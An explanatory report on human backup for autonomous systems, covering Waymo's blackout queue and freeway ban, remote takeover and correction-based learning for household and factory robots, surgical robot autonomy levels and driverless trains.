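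California has taken a lighter approach. In May 2026, the state's utilities commission asked Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, fleet management measures and messages to riders, and the commission's staff approved its expansion in August. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, as had happened to transit in San Francisco. The staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest in that procedure because the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees the cars' safety on the road.

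### Surge staff

At the end of the March hearing, Mahmood said that Waymo needed more staff and a much larger workforce available in emergencies. In the queueing example, answering three times the usual number of requests would keep 150 agents busy, so the company would need more than twice its 70 agents. Most of that larger staff would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Calling people in from home is cheaper but slower. About 1,000 cars would already be stuck ten minutes after the surge began, so staff who logged on after half an hour could shorten the jam but not prevent it. They would also need recent practice, because an agent who answers questions only twice a year is likely to be slow and make mistakes. Agents already at work are a better source of extra capacity. When a blackout affects only one city, a company can postpone less urgent work, such as checking whether cabins are clean.

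Waymo has a team of incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists on call. They can coordinate a response, but they are not backup staff for handling requests for help from the cars. Supervisors at the hearing also discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars. Couriers are already spread around a city, which is useful when towing crews are stuck in traffic, but they would need training and some authority to move a car.

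### Triage

Triage gets help first to the cars that do the most harm by waiting, though it adds no capacity. Suppose 1,500 cars are in the queue and 1 in 20 is blocking a junction or an emergency vehicle. If agents answer in order of arrival, those 75 cars wait about 11 minutes like all the others. If agents take them first, they answer all 75 in about half a minute, and the remaining cars wait only half a minute longer.

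This is by far the cheapest remedy, and Waymo told the hearing that it was creating such a system. It is hard to know which cars are urgent. A car can report that it is standing in a junction, but it may not detect an ambulance three vehicles behind it. The city knows where its ambulances are, so triage works much better with a line to the dispatch centre that does not leave callers waiting for 53 minutes.

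### Fewer confirmations

Waymo's most important change was to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars need less confirmation before crossing at dark signals there. In the queueing example, there would have been no backlog if a measure like this had brought requests back from six per car per hour to two. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals, which should warn its managers earlier than they were warned in December.

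How much removing the confirmations would reduce safety depends on how often agents prevented a mistake. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment. If agents almost always agreed with the car, the confirmations contributed little to safety and caused the jam. If agents prevented a dangerous crossing even once in 1,000 crossings, removing the confirmations could have led to about seven dangerous crossings that Saturday. Waymo must have the records to calculate this, but it has not published them.

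Marking a region as blacked out also creates a shared weakness, because a mistake by the person or system that decides where the blackout is would affect every car in the area at once. The safest design would use the mark only to make a car trust its own cameras more readily, so that it still stops at a working red light.

### Orders to park

A company can also take its cars off the road. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's own account, the trouble began almost an hour before it suspended service, and the first signals had failed five hours before that. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. But it could have stopped accepting new trips and let the existing ones finish, which would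 have emptied most of the cars within about half an hour.

A parked car sends no questions to remote staff and, if it has parked properly, blocks nobody. The order to park has to come early, though, because once the streets are jammed, hundreds of cars looking for kerb space add to the traffic, and the depots may have no power, as happened at some of Waymo's that afternoon. The cars also need a working connection to receive the order. To cover a failure like the one suspected in Wuhan, each car would need a standing instruction to find a legal parking space by itself if it loses contact for more than a few minutes.

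Waymo tried an early reduction on 18 November 2026, when it cut the number of cars on the road ahead of a storm it had been tracking, then paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). In San Francisco, one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. That seems a much better result than in December, although a morning storm and an evening blackout are hard to compare. An early reduction also depends on a forecast, and earthquakes can't be forecast a day ahead.

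The company did less well on 4 July, even though the date of the fireworks was known in advance. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026) describes how dozens of the company's cars got stuck in the traffic leaving the display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and could no longer follow an order to park, so crews had to tow them away.

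## Human takeover of household, factory and surgical robots

When a robot with arms fails, stopping can leave a hazard behind, because the robot may be holding a glass, steadying an elderly person or sealing a box. A stranded robotaxi may block a lane, but it is not gripping or supporting anything in this way. Whoever takes over a robot with arms has to deal with the object or person it was handling as well as the robot.

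### A robot with a hot pan

Suppose that a household robot is carrying a frying pan of hot oil at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, when its software loses track of the table. As the robot slows down, the oil surges forward and its surface tilts. In a pan 24 centimetres across, the oil at the front edge rises by about

12 cm × a / g

where a is the robot's deceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot slows at 1 metre per second squared, it needs about a metre to stop and the oil rises 1.2 centimetres. At 4 metres per second squared, it stops within 25 centimetres, but the oil rises nearly 5 centimetres and probably goes over the rim. Sloshing makes both figures worse. An abrupt stop to avoid a child could therefore splash the child with oil.

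After the robot has come to a halt, it still has the pan:

| Response | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Cut the power | The arm goes limp or the robot falls, and the oil spills |
| Freeze with the motors on | The pan stays within reach of a child until the battery runs down |
| Put the pan down | The nearest surface is cluttered, unstable or flammable |
| Wait for a remote operator | Nobody is free, or the connection fails |

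The robot's best plan is probably to slow gently, keep the pan level and put it down in a place chosen before lifting the pan. Engineers could require the robot to always have such a place within reach, much as some backup controllers keep a checked escape plan ready. A remote operator could then take as long as necessary.

Grippers have no default that is safe in every case. A hand that is crushing someone's finger should open, but one holding a heavy part above someone's foot should stay closed. In a factory, engineers usually know what the robot will lift and can choose a gripper that opens or stays closed accordingly when the power fails. A household robot might face both situations on the same day.

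1X has ruled out having its home humanoid, NEO, lift anything hot, sharp or very heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This restriction defines the robot's operating domain by objects, rather than by roads and weather as for self-driving cars, and it works only if the robot can recognise, for example, that a pan is hot.

### Learning from takeovers

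Most failures of robot arms are less dramatic, such as a missed grasp or a crumpled sleeve. A person can then teleoperate the robot for a few seconds, controlling its limbs directly from a distance, until it is past the difficulty. The computer records the person's movements, and engineers use them to train the next version to handle that situation.

The method grew out of a problem with robots that learn only from demonstrations. Such a robot makes a small error, which takes it into a situation the demonstrator never encountered. With no example to follow, it makes a larger error. An earlier method, DAgger, had an expert supply the correct action in situations the half-trained robot had reached. But the expert's commands took effect only some of the time. People steering a machine that responds intermittently tend to overcorrect, as if the controls were lagging, and their actions become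 poor training data.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the expert full control during each correction:

1. People demonstrate the task, and the robot learns a first version by copying them.
2. The robot performs the task while an expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the robot has entered an unsafe situation, the expert takes over and steers it back to safety.
4. The computer adds the expert's actions during this recovery to the training data.
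5. The expert returns control to the robot, which carries on.
6. After a batch of runs, engineers retrain the robot on all the data and start again from step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on driving rather than on handling objects. A car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Training began with 10,000 recorded actions, and each of five rounds was meant to add 2,000 more. In simulation, the car learned to stay on the road and avoid collisions faster than with DAgger or copying alone. The last round produced fewer corrections than planned because the car rarely needed correcting.

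They also recorded the learned controller's uncertainty each time the expert took over. They averaged the values from the most recent quarter of takeovers to set a threshold above which the controller was probably unreliable. They suggested using this threshold later to decide when to switch to a more conservative controller, so that the expert's judgement would still be useful once the expert was no longer watching.

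The method needs someone who can recognise danger and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where nobody can. When they used it on a real car, they simulated the obstacles and kept a separate safety driver on board. A person supervising a robot arm that folds towels has more time to react, which helps explain why the method has spread among robots that handle objects.

### Espresso, laundry and cardboard boxes

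Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general-purpose models for robots, combines corrections with trial and error. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and attempts during which an expert sometimes takes over.

People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot succeeds, and the software uses these predictions to score individual actions. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, the robot takes 10, and the network then predicts 80. The robot has used 10 steps to get 20 steps closer, so those actions score +10. If the prediction had risen to 120, they would have scored −30.

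Actions that score above a threshold get the label "positive", as do all human corrections, and the rest get "negative". The model trains on all of them, so it also learns what poor actions look like. In use, engineers set the label to "positive" to get the better behaviour.

| Task | Corrections in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Making a double espresso | Yes | Roughly half as many failures; more than twice as many successes per hour |
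| Folding button-up shirts | Yes | Roughly half as many failures; more than twice as many successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | In 360 of 960 attempts per round | Twice as many successes per hour after two rounds; about 90% success at both folding and labelling |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | None in a two-round test | 50% more successes per hour; over 90% success |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | None | 97% success after two rounds |

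The final models succeeded at least 90% of the time on every main task except the button-up shirts. If the espresso failure rate fell by half to 10%, it started at about 20%. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

The robot improved in both T-shirt tests without any corrections, so takeovers were not essential. Amin and colleagues think corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They are less useful for increasing its speed, because taking over is disruptive and even experts do it inconsistently. People also had to judge every attempt and reset the scene afterwards, work that is not included in a count of takeovers.

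A customer would want to know how many interventions a robot needs per hour. Two companies that use these models give the closest published figures in a report by Physical Intelligence (2026). Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Including Weave's own data in the model's early training halved interventions per load and reduced repeated missed grasps by 42%.

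One of Ultra's robots, which pack online orders in warehouses, worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, as in Weave's figures, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They would have stepped in about four times an hour if each intervention took 30 seconds, or 13 times if each took 10. By the fan-out calculation used for robotaxis, one person could in theory serve 28 such robots, or about 19 if that person is to be busy at most 70% of the time. The companies chose which results to publish, so an average shift may well need more help.

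### When the correction is wrong

Treating every correction as a good example assumes that people correct well. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a test of this assumption in which eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. The paper's method therefore treats corrections as soft guidance, not as the right answer.

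This result is less damning than it looks because it compares single actions, and a person might make several clumsy movements and still free a stuck gripper. But it suggests that a robot learns more from recorded takeovers about getting unstuck than about avoiding danger. A robot moving towards someone's face can appear to be making good progress until it hits them.

Corrections are probably worse on humanoids. *ROVE* (2026), which studies humanoids with dexterous hands, treats takeover data as a mixture of useful recoveries and noise, with some of the noise caused by misalignment when control switches. For example, an operator's fingers may be open while the robot's are closed around a cup. If the robot copies them immediately, it drops the cup. The operator should first match the robot's grip, or the software should ignore the initial difference and follow only changes from that point.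 If the robot is holding a pan of hot oil, handling this mismatch could matter more than taking over quickly.

Some training methods also give corrections extra weight. The single-robot method that *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses for comparison stores corrections twice, once with the robot's other experience and once in a separate set of demonstrations. Training draws equally from both, so a few minutes of human control can have as much influence as hours of the robot's own work. This makes training efficient if the corrections are good, but the robot would learn an operator's bad habits just as easily.

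Rare failures produce few corrections. If a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks and performs 100 tasks a day, engineers would wait more than three months on average for one example. A hundred such robots would produce an average of one a day. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) makes this case for learning from a whole fleet's successes, failures and occasional human interventions. Shared training also spreads any error it introduces to every robot, which could lead to a common-cause failure.

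### Which robot gets help first

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide a few people among many robots that learn from their help. They measure the result as return on human effort:

return = (people / robots) × tasks completed / (1 + time people spend helping)

Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots, which complete 5,000 tasks with 200 units of help. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 201, or about 2.5. If the robots complete the same tasks with half the help, the return almost doubles.

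The rule that performed best gives each robot a priority and sends free people to the robots at the top of the list:

1. Robots that have failed and cannot continue, such as a humanoid that has fallen over, come first.
2. Robots whose learned controller is most uncertain come next.
3. Robots that seem likely to fail soon come last.

A robot outside these groups gets no help, even if someone is free. A person who starts helping a robot must stay for a minimum time. For an initial period, the rule leaves failed robots where they are so that people can spend the time teaching other robots. Getting a poorly trained robot working again achieves little if it immediately fails again.

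Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. Their rule achieved a return up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. But on the cube task it led to more drops than some alternatives, perhaps because resetting the robots promptly gave them more chances to fail.

The simulated supervisors were programs that could already do the tasks. They assessed each situation perfectly and could switch robots instantly, whereas real people need several seconds to understand a new scene. With two people and four real arms pushing blocks, the rule still did best, but only by a small margin. The people often had several equally good ways to push a block, so their examples made the robot uncertain about which to choose, even when it did not need help.

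The measure can also rise when robots complete fewer tasks. If the robots in the earlier example complete only 1,000 tasks but receive 10 units of help, the return rises from 2.5 to 9.1. A manager who pursued this number alone could give the fleet too little help. The measure also has no separate penalty for injuries or broken objects.

Household robots would need a different order of priorities. Ranking failed robots first and at-risk robots last would mean helping a robot that has fallen over beside a laundry basket before one that is about to lose its grip on a hot pan. A better rule would rank requests by the harm that each minute of waiting is likely to cause, divided by the time needed to help. *Value as Memory* (2026) names two later systems, Sirius-Fleet and ARMADA, that allocate operators or ask for help only when necessary. Their main purpose is to collect corrections on a larger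 scale rather than to prevent harm.

### What NEO's owners agree to

1X presented NEO as a consumer product in October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) listed a price of $20,000 for early buyers or $499 a month for subscribers. If NEO does not know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot through it. NEO is supposed to learn from the session.

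1X's statements about how much NEO does by itself are hard to reconcile. Its product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes the robot as working "autonomously by default". But The Jerusalem Post reports that chief executive Bernt Børnich has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first. Both could be true if NEO tries familiar chores by itself and most chores are unfamiliar. OODAloop reports that 1X has not specified which functions will work without a person.

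The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through the robot's cameras. Owners have several ways to limit this:

- They choose when an operator can connect and which chores the operator performs.
- They can close off parts of the home to the robot.
- They can have the software blur people in the operator's view.
- They must approve remote control before it begins.

Børnich acknowledges that a security breach remains possible. An intruder who took over NEO could watch a family, as with a hacked security camera, and could also open drawers.

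Data collection is a separate matter from live viewing. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X promises not to sell chore data or build profiles of owners, and says owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Børnich has said that the company cannot improve the product without owners' data. An owner who opts out therefore still benefits from recordings made in other people's homes. Guests, children and cleaners also appear in those recordings, though only the owner has agreed to the terms.

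Blurring people in the operator's view protects their privacy but can make them less safe, because the operator may not notice a toddler's hand beside a cupboard door. The software could show the outline of the body while hiding the face and other details, but it would have to do so reliably even for someone partly hidden behind a table.

Expert Mode is also a poor fallback for emergencies, because it runs by appointment. If NEO gets stuck while holding a glass vase, an operator may not be available, and the owner may be in a meeting and unable to approve the connection. 1X could let owners consent in advance to a brief connection after a failure, with the operator's view limited to the robot's hands. The robot also needs a safe way to wait until an operator connects.

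1X has a financial reason to reduce its operators' work. Assuming an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 monthly subscription covers about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. The Robot Report published the opposite suggestion, that 1X should sell remote labour, with workers operating robots in homes, hotels and care facilities. The robots could then run on less capable software, but a stranger would be controlling the robot in a customer's home whenever it worked.

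### Demonstrations and service

NEO had no service record yet in early November 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called it "upcoming" but noted that the chief executive had promised to put robots in homes that year. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X has begun production at a California factory and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026.

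Most public evidence about humanoids comes from their makers' videos. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined how ten of them were labelled on 28 October. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled autonomous, and one from AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH did not identify who was in control. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. None was labelled as steered by a person. A missing label does not mean that a person was steering the robot, and many of these robots are not meant for homes.

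A video can be labeled truthfully and still omit failed takes. A robot that succeeds at each of five chores half the time will complete all five in a row about once in 32 attempts, and the company can publish only that attempt. Ultra's continuous recording of a whole shift is much stronger evidence because it includes any failures.

### Who controls a surgical robot

Surgical robots have long had a person in charge, so the question there is how much that person can hand over. The usual scale, which dates from 2017, has six levels:

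| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
| 1 | Guides or steadies the instruments | Stays in continuous control |
| 2 | Performs a specific task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and watches |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises |
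| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most hospital robots for keyhole surgery are at Level 0 or 1. A surgeon sits at a console, and the instruments follow the surgeon's hands.

In 2025, a system called SRT-H, from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, performed the phase of gallbladder removal in which a surgeon normally clips and cuts the duct and the artery. This phase takes 17 separate tasks. One learned model chooses the next instruction in ordinary language based on the scene, and a second turns that instruction into movements. If a grasp misses, the first model can issue a correction, such as an instruction to move an arm to the left. A person can give the same kind of correction by voice, which is a more limited form of takeover than operating the controls directly.

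The researchers tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It completed the phase on all eight without human intervention, correcting its own errors, but was slower than a surgeon. Eight successes out of eight are impressive for such a long sequence, but a system that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The gallbladders were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. SRT-H did not have to free the gallbladder from the liver. Nobody took over during the eight procedures, so they provide no evidence about how well a surgeon could take over.

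Suppose a surgical instrument starts to move in the wrong direction at 1 centimetre per second. The failure detector developed by Huang and colleagues raised its alarm about a second after a failure, on average. If the surgeon then needs two seconds to respond, the instrument travels about 3 centimetres, which is a long way near a major bile duct. If the software freezes the instrument at the alarm, it travels only about 1 centimetre, and the surgeon can look before acting.

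The two-second figure also applies only to a surgeon who is already at the console with both hands on the controls. The controls have to match the position of the instruments before the surgeon can move the instruments safely, as with the humanoid's grip on the cup. A surgeon who is across the room or watching several operations would take much longer. If the robot itself has failed, the team has to remove the instruments and continue by hand, which may take minutes.

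Freezing a surgical robot in place is not always safe. An instrument holding back tissue can usually stay still, but one that has closed halfway on a bleeding artery has to finish closing or let go. Human approval therefore makes the most sense before an irreversible step. SRT-H makes only two cuts in the phase it performs, so a surgeon could check the clips before each cut without slowing the operation much.

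Researchers still need to test takeovers directly, by having surgeons watch a robot operate for half an hour before it fails unexpectedly. Like the drivers in takeover experiments, these surgeons might take the controls before they fully understand the situation, and they might also be out of practice.

Another approach is to have the robot assist the surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates robots trained by imitation at suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon sews, and concludes that this kind of help is feasible. If the robot lets the thread go slack, the surgeon can pick it up, because their hands are already at the wound and they know what is happening.

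## How far the human role has shrunk

Surgeons stay in the operating theatre with their robots, but some trains carry passengers with no staff on board, and have done so in Kobe since 1981 and in Lille since 1983. Rail engineers grade automation from 1 to 4, and a grade 4 train needs nobody on board to drive it, work the doors or deal with a fault. London's Docklands Light Railway is grade 3. Its trains drive themselves, but an attendant works the doors and can take the controls.

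Metro builders made driverless trains possible mainly by simplifying the railway. They put the track in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, so trains never have to recognise a pedestrian and can run on fixed rules, without learned software. Many lines have a glass wall along the platform, with doors that open only when a train is there. Paris had to add such doors to Line 1, which dates from 1900, before it could run driverless trains there. The signalling lets each train advance only as far as the track is clear. A train that loses contact can stop safely because the signalling also holds back the train behind it.

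People still run these lines from control rooms, where they watch cameras, talk to passengers over intercoms and send staff to stranded trains. When two breakdowns stopped Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain in July 2014, some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. The system had been in service for almost 30 years but still needed staff to reach stranded trains before passengers tried to leave on their own.

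### Robotaxis, trucks and delivery robots

Robotaxis do not run on a closed track, so their operators limit where and when they drive. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports 13 operating areas for Waymo, while other reporters count 15. The difference may depend on whether the counts include cities where only employees can ride. In July, Waymo was preparing to start employee-only driverless trips in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo's fleet has grown from about 3,000 cars in February to nearly 4,500. Amazon's Zoox opened a service in Las Vegas in September 2025 using a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals.

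Driverless trucks keep to a few routes, mostly freeways between depots where people inspect, fuel and load them. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said its system didn't need one. Even a small roadside task can require a person. American rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles within ten minutes, and Aurora needed a federal waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

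Delivery robots have the easiest job. A loaded pavement robot might weigh 45 kilograms and travel at 6 kilometres per hour, with roughly 1/3,000 of the kinetic energy of a robotaxi at 30 miles per hour. It can stop almost anywhere without much danger, though it can still block a wheelchair user. When one gets stuck in snow or on a kerb, an unpaid passer-by often frees it.

### Waymo's crash record

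Waymo has published by far the most evidence on how safe driverless cars are. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The numbers of crashes below come from the rates and reductions that Waymo reports:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
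| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The company's researchers based the human figures on police records and mileage estimates from the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

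People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to a federal estimate, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They made no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those rows probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

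There were only three serious crashes, so luck could have affected the result. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction could plausibly be between 85% and 99%. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, presumably because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. Its cars had 88 such crashes with injuries, against an expected 169.

The independent IIHS study, which used data up to 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Its results for all crashes that a person would normally report were less consistent across cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the cars had driven little there.

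Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results measure different kinds of crash, but the choice of benchmark may also matter. The human injury crash rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix, partly because its cars spend so much time in dense districts.

The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records leave out such vehicles too. It would therefore not count a robotaxi that made two other drivers collide, or one that delayed an ambulance. The researchers also could not adjust for the time of day, because their mileage data gives only annual averages.

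The main limitation of Waymo's "rider-only" record, for the question of human backup, is that it reflects the performance of the cars and their remote helpers together. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, explain that "rider-only" means no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". A remote agent who answers a question about a school bus is not a driver by this definition, so miles driven with that kind of help still count as rider-only.

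Nobody outside Waymo can separate the two, but an invented example shows how much could depend on the agents. Suppose the cars asked for help once every 100 miles and one answer in 10,000 prevented an injury crash. The agents would then have prevented about 270 such crashes. Without them, the cars would have had about 450 instead of 183, still less than half the human figure.

The real effect could be much smaller. A car usually waits when no agent answers, so a fleet without agents might block many more streets but have almost no more crashes.

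### The freeway ban of November 2026

The public could ride in driverless Waymo cars on freeways from November 2025. A year later, Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported that the company had stopped these trips in all five areas that offered them. The cause was a fault that Waymo had already tried to fix twice:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
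|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 25 June | Waymo began to resume freeway trips after updating its software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involved closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame |
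| 6 November | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo updated its software again |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that crews had coned off for construction |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The ban became public, and Waymo paused driverless freeway trips nationwide |
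| 19 November | Waymo filed two recalls |

The events of 5 and 9 November may be the same incident. Potter dates the Highway 101 closure to 5 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the federal recall notice, which reports three cars in coned-off lanes a few days after the 6 November software update. If the later date is right, the cars made the mistake with the new software, and if both dates are right, it happened twice in a week.

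The Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working. The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger trips, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. That is somewhat reassuring, but luck may have played a part, since a car at freeway speed can kill a worker standing behind a line of cones.

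Remote help was part of the fix that had already failed. In its June recall, Waymo told NHTSA that it had enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a freeway construction zone. But nothing prompts a car to request help if it has not recognised the zone. Even if it requests help immediately, at 65 miles per hour it travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds an agent might need to understand the scene. In the original defect, some cars also entered construction zones because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

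The incident on Interstate 280 was a different kind of failure. California police sometimes slow freeway traffic by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights flashing, so that crews ahead can clear debris. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes how the Waymo car moved onto the shoulder to overtake before the police blocked it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by this manoeuvre after moving to California, but staying behind the patrol car anyway. Hogan says this is because driving is partly social, and drivers work out what an officer wants even when no written rule covers it. This fits the premise that some situations need human judgement, though a rule never to overtake a weaving police car would have been enough here.

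The second recall also concerned police. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The software seems to have given too little weight to a person it could no longer detect, as with the woman under the Cruise car. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November. For the closed lanes, its only remedy by the end of the month was to keep its driverless cars off freeways.

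### Shrinking the operating domain

When the operator or a regulator keeps the cars off freeways, that is also a fallback, because it removes the conditions in which the learned controller fails. Its main advantage is that the car does not have to detect anything unusual. For example, a car that cannot recognise a closed lane can still follow a map that excludes the whole freeway.

Waymo used the same method after its cars drove into flooded roads. While engineers worked on the software, its interim remedy, according to NHTSA, was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps.

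Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, an official at the federal regulator, asked Waymo whether it would agree. The district had recorded Waymo's vehicles illegally passing stopped buses 19 times. Waymo updated its software, but most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining came after that update. A ban during those hours would have prevented nearly all of them, but it would also have suspended service at a busy time of day.

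This fallback is slow. California acted six days after the Highway 101 incident, and someone had to notice a pattern first, so the fallback protects people from later failures but not from the current one. It also stops safe freeway driving along with unsafe driving. Passengers who would have used a freeway now travel on streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's crash comparison cannot show whether those passengers are safer because it has no freeway benchmark, though construction workers on the freeway certainly are.

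Restricting where a car may drive itself can also bring people back into it. Waymo still tests on freeways, but with a trained specialist on board (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To remove the specialist again, Waymo must show the state that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The state has set no date for a decision.

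### Closing doors and waking passengers

Much of the remaining human work is physical and needs no expertise. A Waymo car cannot leave if a passenger has left a door open, and older models cannot close the door themselves. In early 2026, the company was paying DoorDash couriers in Atlanta to close them. One courier was offered $6.25, plus $5 once the door was shut. Powered doors would eliminate this job without any improvement in the driving software.

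Sleeping passengers are harder, because a remote agent can talk to them but cannot shake them awake. If a passenger does not respond, the agent has to consider a medical emergency. San Francisco officials complained in early 2023 that Cruise had called 911 three times about unresponsive passengers who turned out to be asleep. The calls were reasonable given what the agents could tell remotely, but each one sent an emergency crew to someone who did not need it.

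Other jobs need someone who can drive. Waymo sends its own crews and tow trucks to stranded cars, but a police officer had to move the car that blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting. An officer could not drive a Zoox vehicle away because it has no manual controls, so its designers need another quick way to move it.

The company pays for its couriers and tow trucks, but the public pays when a firefighter or police officer does the work, and other road users lose time. This weakens the company's incentive to prevent such incidents. A city could correct that by charging for each rescue, much as some cities charge for repeated false burglar alarms. The fee would have to be low enough that agents did not hesitate to call 911 for a passenger who might be ill.

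Texas and California have focused on making companies easier to reach and direct. Since May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas. The company must certify that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. It must also give first responders a plan that explains how to contact its staff, how to tell whether a vehicle is driving itself, and how to remove it from the road. The state can suspend a company that endangers the public.

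Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. The cars must have a two-way voice link so that responders nearby can speak to a remote person. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order on to its cars. A fire chief can therefore shrink the cars' operating domain within minutes instead of days, if the cars still have a connection.

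### Will better models remove the people?

Koopman expects people to remain necessary beyond this decade, mainly because of the heavy tail of rare situations, which a fleet meets more often as it grows. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If each car drove as far as it does now, requests for help per mile would have to fall by nearly 80% to keep the total constant.

The November events partly support Koopman's position. Closed lanes are not even rare, and the same type of error returned after Waymo had updated its software, changed its operations and added remote help. But seven months of trouble on one kind of road is weak evidence about what cars will be able to do in 2030.

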